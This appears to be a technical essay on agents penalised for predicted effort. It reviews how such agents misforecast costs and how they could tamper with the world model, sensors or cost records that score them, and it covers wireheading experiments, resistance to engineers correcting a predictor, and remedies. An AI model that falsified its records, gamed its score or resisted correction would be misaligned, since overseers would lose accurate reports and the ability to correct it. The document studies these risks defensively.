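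### Newer models and forecasts in minutes

Agents sometimes overstate how much time they will need. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three newer agents how many minutes they would take on each of 222 tasks, which included programming, office work and research, and then timed them in separate runs with no time limit. Most forecasts were too high.

| Agent | Forecasts that were too high | Median forecast | Median actual time | Typical ratio of forecast to actual time |
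|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 1.4 |
| Fable 5.1 | 63% | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 1.3 |

In a preliminary study, Sol and the earlier Fable 5 gave estimates three to four times longer for a skilled professional than for themselves, so the agents were not simply quoting how long the work would take a person.

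The change of direction could come from the newer models or from the unit. Time depends on how fast the provider's computers run the model, which the agent has little information about, and re-reading old text need not take time in proportion to its length. In an earlier experiment, reported in Garikaparthi's *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026), time forecasts for multi-step tasks were wrong by a factor of 5 to 10. When asked afterwards, GPT-4o estimated that tasks that had run for 10 minutes had taken 30 seconds, so models have evidently not always overstated their time.

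The size of the bias matters less to a designer than its consistency. Sol's forecasts rose almost in proportion to the actual time, so dividing them by three would remove much of the bias. No single multiplier would correct the token forecasts that Bai and colleagues collected, because they hardly rose when actual token use did. A multiplier large enough for the tasks that used many tokens would make the forecasts for the others far too high.

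Ouyang and colleagues repeated the token test on newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but reported only the size of the errors, not their direction. They asked each agent for a range that should contain the actual cost 90 per cent of the time. Across repeated runs of a set of tasks, ranges given before the work began contained it 53 per cent of the time, so the agents were far too sure of their forecasts.

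### The case for asking the agent

Bai and colleagues nevertheless argue for letting agents forecast their own costs. The agent that will do the job has information about which parts of the code it would explore, which tools it would use and how much planning it would do, all of which a separate predictor would have to reconstruct. Asking the agent also requires no additional model or training. They think such forecasts could at least identify expensive tasks early enough to warn the user. Jiaxin Pei, a co-author, was blunter, telling Smith that agents are "not capable of predicting their own token costs".

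Ouyang and colleagues compared each agent's cost forecasts on SWE-bench Verified with a baseline that always predicted the median cost of that model's other tasks. The agents inspected the code before answering, and their average error was between 12 and 22 per cent smaller than the baseline's, depending on the model. The agents' information therefore helps, but not very much. A separately trained predictor did about as well as the agents before the work began and better once it was under way.

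The advantage may be small partly because an agent has no detailed plan until it starts. Bai and colleagues collected forecasts and repairs in separate sessions, so an agent did not have to follow any approach it came up with while forecasting. Designers could make the agent write down a plan and keep to it, which would make the forecast more informative but would also stop the agent from changing course when the plan turns out to be wrong.

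Under an effort penalty, the agent's inside knowledge is also a drawback. If only the agent knows how much exploring and planning it intends to do, nobody else can tell before the work starts whether a low forecast reflects a modest plan or is false.

### Adding a penalty to forecasts that are already low

The agents in these experiments understated their token use even without a penalty, so understatement alone is not evidence that an agent is acting strategically. Honest error is the most plausible cause, since the growth of the context and overconfidence about success can explain much of the understatement. However, the experiments do not rule out a bias from earlier training. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and if people prefer optimistic estimates, a model could have learned to give them before anyone asked it for a token forecast.

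Reinforcement learning with a penalty on predicted effort would start from these low forecasts and could push them lower. Designers who then noticed the underestimates might attribute them to the ordinary error they had seen before.

Even without further training, existing forecast errors could let a more expensive plan outscore a less expensive one, if the agent underestimates the more expensive plan's cost by more. Bai and colleagues found that forecasts fell furthest short on the most expensive tasks. But an effort penalty affects the choice between plans for the same task, where forecasts could be more or less accurate.

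A direct test would ask an agent to forecast the same tasks several times with and without a penalty on the forecast, then measure the time or tokens it actually used in each case. If the forecasts fell while actual use stayed the same, the penalty would be responsible for the drop. Designers would have to repeat the test after training with the penalty, since an agent that ignores a penalty in its instructions may still learn from one in its reward. They would also have to test each model and unit separately, because a correction that rightly lowers Sol's forecasts in minutes would make an understated token forecast even lower.

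## An agent able to alter the world model that scores it

A planning agent may never have to state a forecast, as a coding agent does when it predicts its token use, because the scoring formula can use the predicted effort of each plan directly from the agent's world model. Such an agent cannot lower its penalty by stating a smaller number, but it may be able to change the model. If it can alter the files that store the model, or the sensors that supply the model's data, it can reduce the predicted effort of its plans while the work stays the same. This is tampering, even if the agent then accurately reports what the altered model predicts.

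The theory that covers this case is about rewards in general, not effort specifically. Under this theory, an agent's incentive to tamper with its model depends on which model it uses to evaluate a future in which it has tampered. The agent can gain from tampering if it uses the altered model, but generally not if it uses its current one.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) imagines a "delusion box", a device between an agent and the world that lets the agent rewrite its own observations. Part of each action affects the world, and the rest is a small program that sets how the box changes what the agent observes. At the start, the box passes on every observation unchanged. The paper analyses idealised planners that consider every computable world consistent with their experience, which no real computer could do.

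Whether an agent uses the box depends on what gives it utility, the quantity it tries to maximise. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, so it programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. It does this even before it is certain that the box exists. Suppose the agent averages a reward of r without the box and believes the box exists with probability P. Its expected reward per step is at least P if it uses the box and at most P × r + (1 − P) if it ignores it. The agent therefore uses the box by the time P exceeds 1 ÷ (2 − r), which is two thirds when r is 0.5.

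An agent that earns utility when its observations show that it has reached a goal also uses the box to feed itself the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. An agent that earns utility by predicting its next observation feeds itself a sequence simple enough to predict without error. Ring and Orseau compared four agents, and only the one that seeks knowledge avoids using the box constantly, because it learns nothing about the world from invented observations.

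The reinforcement-learning agent falsifies only its reward and still sees the rest of the world, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents blind themselves to it. An agent under an effort penalty could similarly falsify the readings from an electricity meter and leave its other observations intact. If its world model treated the false readings as accurate, it would soon predict low costs, even though the agent never altered the model directly.

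### Utility computed from the agent's model

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposed a way to remove the incentive to use the delusion box. The agent first infers a model of the world from its actions and observations, then computes its utility from the state of the modelled world. Hibbard compares this to his concern for his dogs. When they are out of sight, he judges their happiness from his beliefs about them, so he avoids illusions that would make those beliefs wrong.

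Designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. They use a specification, such as "John Smith is healthy", which the agent later matches to something in the model. For effort, the specification might be "the electricity the data centre uses".

In one of Hibbard's two worked examples, a variable keeps its value for four steps and then changes to a random value. The agent normally observes the variable and earns 1 whenever it predicts the next value correctly. It can be sure of three steps in every four and has an even chance on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. It could also overwrite its observation, but if it always did so, it would have to guess every time and would average 0.5, so it leaves its observations alone.

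This argument only partly applies to effort. Hibbard's agent needs accurate beliefs because it earns utility by being right, whereas an agent penalised on predicted effort benefits from believing its effort is low, whether or not it is. However, an agent that knows it has falsified its meter, and reasons correctly, will ignore the false readings. Its estimate of its effort won't change, so it gains nothing from falsifying the meter. It also loses nothing, unless it needs the readings for something else.

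Hibbard notes that he has two examples and not a general proof, and that the specification may not match anything in the learned model. In a fully predictable world, an agent that has learned an accurate model no longer needs its observations, so it has no reason to protect them. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states more generally that an agent has no incentive to delude itself if its utility depends only on the state of the world outside the delusion box, whereas an agent whose utility is its observed reward does best by fixing that reward at 1.

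Hibbard also points out that an agent must learn a better prediction model from its record of past actions and observations. It cannot recognise one by looking ahead, because it would have to use its current model to do so. This helps distinguish honest learning, which fits the cost predictor to past costs, from tampering, which means choosing a predictor for the scores it will produce.

### Tracing the incentive in a diagram

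*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives a general method for finding such incentives. The method is to draw a causal influence diagram, in which squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantities it maximises and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow into a square marks information the agent has when it makes that decision.

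An agent can have a score-related reason to influence something only if it lies on a chain of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to a diamond. If every chain from a circle to a diamond passes through the agent's later decisions, the agent's only such reason to influence the circle is to make it more informative. A diagram can rule out an incentive but not prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that an effect is possible. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* adds that this kind of analysis is descriptive. It identifies the incentives in a given causal structure, but an incentive changes behaviour only if it enters the agent's decision problem.

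Under an effort penalty, an agent's action today can change tomorrow's forecast, and therefore tomorrow's score, in two ways. The action can change the state of the world, which is what designers want, for example when the agent finds a less wasteful way to work. It can also change the world model that produces the forecast. Designers can block this second route by having the agent evaluate every future with today's model. Tomorrow's model can then affect the result only through the decisions the agent will make with it.

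Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its input. In the effort formula, the reward function subtracts λ times the forecast, which is part of its input. An agent would tamper with the function by setting λ to zero, and with the input by altering its world model. Their own example of input tampering is a robot that earns reward for bringing diamonds to a goal area and can stick pictures of diamonds to its camera lens.

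Their remedy, taken from Hibbard, is a belief-based reward, which the designers compute from the agent's belief state. This is the summary of past actions and observations that the agent uses to plan, and it may be a list of probabilities or the internal state of a neural network. A robot that remembers sticking pictures of diamonds to its own lens can work out that the diamonds are not there, so the pictures bring it no reward.

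An agent that plans over its beliefs is not safe if something other than those beliefs determines its reward. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) analyses an optimal agent of this kind that can take an action that fixes all its future rewards at a set level. The agent has an incentive to take that action if it brings more reward than honest work, and its beliefs help it foresee this result.

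### One edit evaluated in two ways

Suppose again that the job is worth 12 points and takes 10 units of effort, with λ at 1. The agent's world model forecasts the effort correctly, but before starting the job, the agent can edit the model so that all later forecasts fall to 2. The edit takes 1 unit of effort, which counts against the score.

| How the agent evaluates its options | Leave the model alone | Edit the model first |
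|---|---|---|
| By the score it will receive | 12 − 10 = 2 | 12 − 1 − 2 = 9 |
| By its present model | 12 − 10 = 2 | 12 − 1 − 10 = 1 |

An agent that maximises the score it will receive makes the edit, because it expects to score 9 with the edit and 2 without it. An agent that evaluates the future with its present model doesn't make the edit, because that model gives 1 with the edit and 2 without it. Both agents know exactly what the edit would do and that the job would still take 10 units.

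Making the edit harder helps only up to a point, because a lasting edit adds 8 points to the recorded score of every later job like this one. Seven such jobs would more than offset an edit that took 50 units of effort, so an agent with a long future could still find it worthwhile. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that tampering is the rational choice for a capable agent that maximises reward, and that even the prospect of tampering later gives it reason to preserve itself and deceive people in the meantime. Under an effort penalty, such an agent might choose low-effort plans until it could reach the cost predictor, so a good early record would not rule out later tampering. The argument assumes that the agent maximises the reward it will receive, which evaluation by the present model is meant to prevent.

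Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved a similar result for agents that can rewrite their own goals. In their example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. The agent makes the replacement if it evaluates each future with the utility function it will have at that time. It keeps its original function if it evaluates futures with its current one and foresees that it would win fewer games after the change. Their proof keeps the agent's beliefs fixed, so it applies to a cost predictor only if designers treat the predictor as part of the utility function.

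### Preserving the model or ignoring changes to it

An agent that evaluates plans with its present model can still make different assumptions about its later decisions. A preserving agent takes into account that it will make them with whatever model it has by then. An indifferent agent plans as if it would make them all with its present model.

Claim 8 is that a preserving agent with belief-based rewards may have a reason to keep its predictive model as it is. Claim 9 is that an indifferent agent has no reason to influence its future predictive models, provided it assumes that its later self will not treat those models as information about the world. Both claims apply when the reward function is fixed and the predictive model is private to the agent.

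In the effort case, a fixed reward function means that the value of each job, λ and the rule for reading a cost from the model all stay the same. A private model affects the world only through the agent's own actions. The second assumption, that the model is private, can easily fail in practice. Suppose a manager reads the model's forecasts and approves only jobs with a forecast of 5 or less. The job in the example, with its unedited forecast of 10, would not go ahead, and the agent would score 0. If the agent edits the model, the manager approves the job, which is worth 12 − 1 − 10 = 1 by the agent's present model. Even an agent that evaluates the future with its present model would therefore make the edit.

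When the assumptions hold, a preserving agent can still resist corrections. Suppose the present model mistakenly forecasts 3 units of effort for the job that takes 10, so that this job scores 9, while the modest alternative, worth 5 points for 2 units, scores 3. If engineers correct the forecast to 10, the agent will switch to the modest job, which is a loss of 6 points according to its present model. It would therefore spend up to 6 units of effort to stop the engineers. Evaluation by the present model prevents deliberate tampering here, but makes an accidental error harder to correct.

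An indifferent agent does not object to the correction, because it plans as if it will do the first job whatever happens to the model and so expects to lose nothing. For the same reason, it makes no effort to protect the model from damage. Everitt and colleagues warned in 2016 that such an agent may damage itself by accident, because self-modification does not change the value it assigns to a plan.

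The two agents can behave differently when an edit to the model takes no extra effort. Suppose the model is accurate again, and a routine action, such as clearing disk space, would also lower all forecasts to 2. A preserving agent foresees that it would then choose the 12-point job over the modest one. Its present model values that choice at 2 points after the effort penalty, compared with 3 for the modest job, so it avoids the action. An indifferent agent expects 3 points either way and might or might not take the action. Designers who expect to correct the predictor would probably prefer an indifferent agent, but they would have to protect the predictor from accidents themselves.

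### Training can find the edit without a plan

Claims 8 and 9 describe what an agent has reason to do under a given objective. Reinforcement learning may produce an agent with a different objective, because it strengthens whatever behaviour came before a high recorded score.

Suppose an agent attempts the job 100 times during training. In 99 attempts it leaves the cost predictor alone and scores 2. In the other, it deletes a file while tidying up, which lowers the predicted cost to 2 and raises the recorded score to 9. The average score is 2.07, so an algorithm that compares each attempt with the average reinforces the behaviour in that attempt in proportion to the difference, 6.93. The agent did not foresee this effect and its plan did not refer to the predictor, but if this happens often enough, deleting the file could become a habit.

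The designers can prevent this by scoring each attempt with a copy of the predictor saved before the attempt. The attempt with the deletion then scores 12 − 1 − 10 = 1, which is below the average, so training weakens the behaviour. They also have to restore the predictor afterwards, or the edited version will become the "present model" for the next attempt.

The choice of learning algorithm matters too, but it does not solve the problem. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies agents whose actions a supervisor or a fault may change before they take effect. Methods that search for the behaviour with the highest total reward learn to get around these changes. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action assuming the best actions will follow, behaves in the long run as if its actions were never changed. On this basis, Everitt and colleagues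 suggest that Q-learning agents may be naturally indifferent to some changes to themselves.

That indifference would not protect a score that the agent can raise by tampering. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) points out that Q-learning converges in simple settings to the behaviour that maximises observed reward, even when that reward is wrong. In such settings, a Q-learning agent will learn to delete a file if doing so raises its recorded score.

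Language models can quickly learn in training to exploit a score they control, as an experiment in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) shows. Africa and Ting trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer questions and then grade their own answers between 0 and 1. In one condition the grade was the reward, and in another the models still graded themselves but an external measure of quality set the reward. The tasks were judging film reviews, doing simple arithmetic and summarising news articles.

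When the larger model's own grade set its reward, its reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. With an external reward and no self-grading, its accuracy was about 0.20. The gap between grade and accuracy on summaries was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and 0.55 when it did not, so much of the gap was ordinary overconfidence. On film reviews, where right and wrong answers are clearer, self-grading produced a gap of only about 0.20. The smaller model inflated its grades for arithmetic but still got 75 per cent of the answers right, so a false score can rise even while a model does useful work.

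Africa and Ting call this wireheading, which means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task. Their models only reported a number, so in the terms used here the result is a bias learned in training, not tampering. It is still relevant to an agent that can edit its world model, because such an agent, like their models, doesn't need an explicit plan to raise its score. But the experiment gives little evidence of how often an agent would stumble on a useful edit, which is much harder to find than a high grade.

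Designers can also reduce the incentive by basing part of the training penalty on measured effort. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which is about training neural networks to care for others, takes a similar approach. It defines its measure on the actual state of the recipient of care and calculates how much of the training signal can come from reports instead. The same calculation is simple for the effort example. If a share q of the penalty for the job comes from the forecast and the rest from the actual cost, an attempt with the edit scores

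12 − 1 − (2q + 10(1 − q)) = 1 + 8q

An honest attempt scores 2, so the edit raises the score only if q exceeds one eighth. A fairly small reliance on the forecast is therefore enough to make the edit worthwhile.

### Misreading a model that nobody has altered

A penalty can understate effort even if the agent never alters its world model. Everitt and colleagues point out that a belief-based reward works only if the reward function interprets the belief state correctly. Otherwise the agent can get a high reward by entering belief states that the function misinterprets.

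For example, the effort formula might count only the electricity the agent expects its own computers to use. A plan to rent another company's servers would then appear to take almost no effort, even though the model correctly predicts that the servers will run for a month. The selection effect favours such a plan. Restoring or protecting the model would not help, because the error is in how the formula uses the model's predictions.

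Further training can create a similar error. Everitt and colleagues describe two models that store the same belief differently, so that 90 per cent confidence in one state is (0.9, 0.1) in the first and (0.1, 0.9) in the second. A cost predictor might likewise switch from megajoules to kilowatt-hours during training. It would then store 36 megajoules as 10, and a formula still written for megajoules would understate the energy by 72 per cent.

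The model may also contain no information about effort. Representing something improves a model's predictions of observations only if a later observation could reveal it. If the agent never sees an electricity bill or a meter, its model can predict everything the agent will observe without tracking electricity. Showing the agent its bills would help, but would also give it a record to falsify.

These errors are at least easier to find if the agent does not tamper with its predictive model. Everitt and colleagues note that the relation between the world and the belief state then stays stable, so people can in principle learn to interpret it.

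### When the records themselves may be wrong

A faulty sensor or earlier tampering may already have put false information into the current model. In a 2017 paper on corrupted rewards, Everitt and colleagues studied how far an agent can correct for this. They distinguish the true reward, which reflects what the designers want, from the observed reward, which may be wrong in some states. In one of their examples, a household robot short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower and so observes the maximum reward.

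Without further information, the robot cannot tell whether the false reward is the one for standing in the shower or the one for baking cakes, because both explanations fit its observations. Everitt and colleagues prove that if any pattern of corruption is possible, every agent's worst-case loss is at least half of the largest loss that any behaviour could bring. An agent with a record of 2 units for one plan and 10 for another is in a similar position, since the first plan may really take only 2 units of effort or its record may be wrong.

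An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one does not necessarily do better. Suppose it can move freely, most states offer a reasonable reward, and at most two of ten risky states are corrupt. In the worst case, it still loses an average of 0.9 out of a possible 1 point per step, because it may settle permanently on a corrupt state that looks like the best one. An agent could therefore prefer a plan because its cost is wrongly recorded as low, even if the agent isn't trying to tamper with the records.

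One proposed remedy is decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn the reward of one state while it is in another. If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2q states, since most of those observations must be correct. For effort, the equivalent would be several independent records of the same job, such as a server log, a cloud provider's bill and a building's electricity meter. Three records would be enough if they all measured the same quantity and at most one could be wrong, but an agent able to alter two of them could defeat the check.

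Everitt and colleagues also suggest that an agent choose at random among good options instead of always taking the one that looks best. If 1,000 plans have acceptable scores and 10 of those scores depend on corrupted forecasts, an agent that always takes the highest score may well choose a corrupted plan. Choosing at random reduces that chance to 1 per cent. The agent gives up some performance, and the method works only when good plans greatly outnumber corrupted ones.

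### A model shared with the planner

An agent that uses the same model for planning and scoring has a practical reason not to corrupt it. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a short note on Hibbard's proposal, observes that an agent with an inaccurate model will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading. Its example is a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it. Similarly, an agent that convinces itself that every job takes 2 units of effort may run out of battery halfway through one that takes 10.

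Everitt and colleagues describe the same restraint in agents whose reward function uses the agent's own observations. Such an agent may need the information that tampering would destroy. If the reward function has separate observations, the agent can tamper without losing any information, so its overall incentive to tamper is stronger.

However, the restraint may be weak. In the worked example, suppose the edit also makes the agent plan badly, so that it fails at the job with probability p and earns nothing for it. Its expected score after the edit is then

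12 × (1 − p) − 1 − 2 = 9 − 12p

This is greater than the honest score of 2 unless p is above 58 per cent, so an agent that maximises the score it will receive would accept more than an even chance of failing at the job. Wasted effort would not deter it either, because the penalty counts only the forecast. The agent's score suffers only if the corrupted model reduces the value of its plans.

The agent could also avoid most of the damage with a more precise edit. It might change only the number used in the scoring formula, or keep an accurate record of costs in its planning notes. It would then be like Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent, which falsifies its reward but still sees everything else. Sharing a model between scoring and planning works best as a safeguard when the scoring formula uses the same quantities the planner needs, because falsifying them would then also damage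 the agent's planning.

Some current systems train an agent's belief model together with the part that acts. In *Agent-BRACE* (2026), the belief model is a language model that states beliefs about the environment and labels each with a degree of certainty. If the output has the right format, the belief model's reward is the average of four parts: whether each update fits the latest observation, whether the beliefs match the true state of the environment, how varied the certainty labels are, and whether the agent succeeds at its task. The system has no effort penalty. If designers subtracted predicted effort from the task reward, the task part of the belief model's reward would favour beliefs that made plans appear to need little effort. The part that compares beliefs with the true state could counteract this, but only if the designers had a true record of effort to include in the comparison.

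A cost predictor used only for scoring does not restrain the agent in this way, because the agent can corrupt it without harming its own planning. A capable agent probably has another way to predict costs. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that agents capable of reaching a wide range of goals must have learned a model that predicts their environment, even if nobody gave them one. The agent's planning can therefore reveal a fault in the separate predictor. If an agent charges its battery with 10 units before a job that the predictor estimates will use 2, its own model probably still contains the higher figure.

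## A cost predictor that learns from the agent's own runs

An agent that cannot edit its cost predictor can still change the forecasts if designers retrain the predictor on records of the agent's work. Databases already use predictors of this kind. *How Good are Learned Cost Models, Really?* (2025) explains that a learned cost model uses the running times of earlier queries to predict how long a query plan will take, and that the database uses such predictions to choose a plan. An agent under an effort penalty would benefit from records that make its work appear to take little effort, because they lower its later forecasts.

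### Which runs reach the records

Suppose a job takes 4 or 16 units of effort equally often. A predictor trained on every run learns the average, 10. If the records contain only the 4-unit runs, it learns 4. Each record is correct and nobody has altered the predictor, but the forecast is 6 units too low. If the job is worth 12 points and λ is 1, the job's score rises from 2 to 8.

The gap need not be complete. If a share k of the expensive runs reaches the records, then

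forecast = (4 + 16k) ÷ (1 + k)

so losing half of the expensive runs lowers the forecast from 10 to 8.

A time limit often stops expensive runs before their full cost is known. In the experiments in *Efficient Benchmarking of Algorithm Configuration Procedures via Model-Based Surrogates* (2017), between 11 and 38 per cent of runs were stopped this way. A database method in *Query Performance Tuning with Optimal Exploration of Optimizer Cost Model Parameter Space* (2026) uses a stricter limit. Whenever a plan finishes within the limit, its time becomes the new limit, so the method records full times only for plans that beat the best one so far.

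Recording a stopped run as if it had finished at the time limit does not solve the problem. With a limit of 8, the predictor in the example would predict 6, the average of 4 and 8. Tornede, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2021), in *Machine Learning for Online Algorithm Selection under Censored Feedback*, note that this practice and dropping the stopped runs both lead to systematic underestimates of running time. They add that the error may matter more when a system learns as it works, because the same data also determine what it tries next. Another common practice is to record ten times the limit, which would raise the forecast in the example to 42. A better method is to treat a stopped run as evidence that the cost was above 8, but the designers must then make an assumption about how far above 8 such costs usually are.

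An agent can also cause the gap by abandoning jobs that turn out to need a lot of effort, or by choosing only easy ones. If it abandons jobs because they are going badly, the low forecast is an honest error by the predictor. Reinforcement learning can make abandoning them a habit if doing so raises the agent's score, and the low forecast is then a bias learned in training. If the agent abandons them to lower the forecast, it is tampering, though the records look the same in all three cases.

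The forecasts also affect which runs take place. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of a bank, which never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid a loan. Similarly, an agent that avoids plans with high forecasts never finds out whether those forecasts were too high. It does carry out plans with low forecasts, so complete records would eventually correct an understatement, but only after the agent has spent the effort.

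### Low forecasts without manipulation

Cost predictors that learn from an agent's runs can be too low even if the agent has not altered the records. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) studied agents that maximise reward while keeping their total cost under a limit. During training, the predicted costs were consistently lower than averages over 1,000 actual episodes, in several environments and with two training methods.

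Gao and colleagues attribute this to the selection effect. For example, if two plans each cost 10, and each forecast is independently equally likely to be 8 or 12, the lower forecast is 8 three times out of four and averages 9, even though neither forecast is biased. The training methods then use these low forecasts as targets for the predicted cost of earlier steps, so the error accumulates.

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found severe underestimates in an agent that learned from stored runs. Their remedy is to train several predictors and use

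forecast = average prediction + k × standard deviation of the predictions

where k sets the degree of caution. If three predictors give 8, 10 and 12, and k is 2, the forecast is about 13.3. This kept the agent within its cost limit more often, but it can also rule out good plans whose cost is merely uncertain.

Such a margin corrects for noise but not for missing records. Wu and colleagues' predictors all train on the same data, so if the data contain only the low-effort runs from the earlier example, every predictor will predict 4. The standard deviation of their predictions is then zero, and the margin disappears.

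### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses agents that learn what their reward function is while trying to maximise it. Its theory covers a retrained cost predictor because the predictor's forecast is part of the agent's reward function, so a new forecast changes that function.

A learning process is called riggable if the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, can change the expected result of the learning. With a penalty proportional to the forecast, the process is unriggable if the expected final forecast for every plan is the same whatever the agent does. An agent that can choose which runs to record violates this condition because it can make the expected forecast either 4 or 10.

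A stronger condition is that the process is uninfluenceable, which means that what it learns depends only on facts about the environment. The agent's actions may reveal those facts but cannot change the answer. For a cost predictor, the condition is

P(forecast | history) = sum over environments of P(forecast | environment) × P(environment | history)

where the history is everything the agent has done and observed. A predictor that correctly infers a job's average cost from complete records meets this condition.

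Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Being a banker brings a reward of 10 and being a doctor brings 1. If the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable. If the parents always agree, asking either one only reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the process is unriggable, because both answers are equally likely whichever parent the child asks. The child's choice of parent still affects the result whenever the parents disagree.

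An unriggable process can still be open to serious manipulation. For example, an agent might have two jobs, A and B. One is large, worth 20 points and costing 16 units, and the other is small, worth 6 points and costing 4. A is equally likely to be either. Before anybody measures the costs, the agent can swap the labels on the records. The expected forecasts for A and B are both 10 with or without the swap. But after the swap, the large job has the small job's forecast and scores 20 − 4 = 16 instead of 4. Designers who checked only whether the average forecast had changed would miss this.

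A riggable process can also lead an agent to waste effort. Armstrong and colleagues trained agents in a small grid world where each step took 0.1 points off the score. In one version, the agent could learn that the mother would say "banker", but the learning process counted her answer only if the agent asked. So the agent walked to her and back and scored 9.5 points, although going straight to the money would have scored 9.9 under the same goal. An agent under an effort penalty might similarly run easy jobs that nobody needs, because the records of those runs would lower the forecast for a hard job.

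### When ignorance pays

In the same grid world, an agent avoided learning the correct goal. Both parents would have said "doctor", which was worth little, but an agent that asked neither was scored half as a banker and half as a doctor. The agent therefore became a banker without asking and received a nominal score of 4.9. Its score under the correct goal was −0.1, and it could have earned 0.9 by becoming a doctor.

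For effort, this can happen when the agent knows more than the predictor. If the agent knows that a job takes 16 units of effort, but the predictor predicts 10 until it has a record, a recorded run would raise the forecast by 6, so the agent does better by keeping such runs out of the records.

Without that difference in knowledge, learning does not change the expected forecast. If a Bayesian agent, which updates its beliefs by the rules of probability, thinks a job is equally likely to cost 4 or 16, its forecast is 10. Learning the true cost will change the forecast to 4 or 16, which still averages 10. So if the plan is fixed and the penalty is proportional to the forecast, the agent expects the same penalty whether or not it learns the true cost.

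Knowing the cost in advance helps the agent if it can change its plan. Suppose the job is worth 12 points and λ is 1. Without that information, the agent does the job and expects to score 2. If it finds out the cost first, it can do the job when the cost is 4, for a score of 8, and skip it when the cost is 16, for a score of 0, so its expected score is 4.

Other penalties can reward even an honest Bayesian agent for not knowing what a plan will cost. The table compares three penalties for a fixed plan that costs 4 or 12 with equal probability.

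| Penalty | If the agent stays ignorant (forecast 8) | If it finds out (forecast 4 or 12) | Average after finding out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point for every unit | 8 | 4 or 12 | 8 |
| 1 point for every unit above 8 | 0 | 0 or 4 | 2 |
| 1 point for every unit up to 8 | 8 | 4 or 8 | 6 |

Whether information raises or lowers the expected penalty depends on how the penalty curves, a result known as Jensen's inequality. If the penalty is convex, meaning that its slope never falls as the forecast rises, information can raise the expected penalty but never lower it, so an agent with a fixed plan may prefer not to know. The penalty on units above 8 is an example. If the penalty is concave, meaning that its slope never rises, information can lower the expected penalty but never raise it. A fixed penalty for exceeding a ceiling is neither convex nor concave, and the effect of information depends on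 where the ceiling is. If the ceiling is 8, the uninformed agent avoids the penalty, and finding out brings an even chance of incurring it. If the ceiling is 6, the uninformed agent is certain to incur the penalty, and finding out brings an even chance of avoiding it.

This strategic ignorance involves no understatement, because 8 is the correct expected cost, so better forecasting incentives would not remove it. Designers could penalise every unit of cost equally or measure the cost themselves before the agent chooses. But an equal penalty per unit would give up the advantage of a convex one, which can spare ordinary jobs while heavily penalising plans that take over a data centre.

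### Experiments on learners that change their own data

In an early experiment on this kind of incentive, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learning systems would improve their performance by changing the data they later receive. The researchers call such a change auto-induced distributional shift. They call the incentive to cause it hidden if the system does not learn to act on it, even though doing so would improve its performance.

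In one of their tests, the agent plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the agent half a point now and gains it one point in the next round. Training used only the current reward, so the agent should have learned never to cooperate. With simple training methods, it almost always did learn this.

The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that cooperated in one round scored better in the next, so they were more likely to survive. With large populations, cooperation became common. A prediction test had a similar outcome, with learners predicting one number poorly because this made another number easier to predict later.

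Population-based training was not the only method that led to cooperation. Agents trained with a form of Q-learning that considered only the current reward cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. An agent that keeps repeating its last move usually cooperates just after having cooperated, when its reward is higher because of the earlier move, and Q-learning credits that reward to the current move. A habit of recording only low-effort runs could be reinforced in the same way, because the agent would usually be following the habit when its forecasts were low.

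Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment so that one learner's investment benefits another. It reduced cooperation to nearly the level of simple training in most settings, although up to 20 per cent remained with 10 learners and very frequent replacement. It did not work well in a simulated news service, where population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy sooner but changed users' interests faster and further.

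For a cost predictor, the nearest equivalent is to train one predictor on the runs of many agents. Suppose 20 agents do the 4-or-16 job equally often, and one of them leaves out its high-cost runs. The shared forecast falls only from 10 to about 9.85, and all 20 agents benefit equally. But if all 20 do the same, the forecast still falls to 4.

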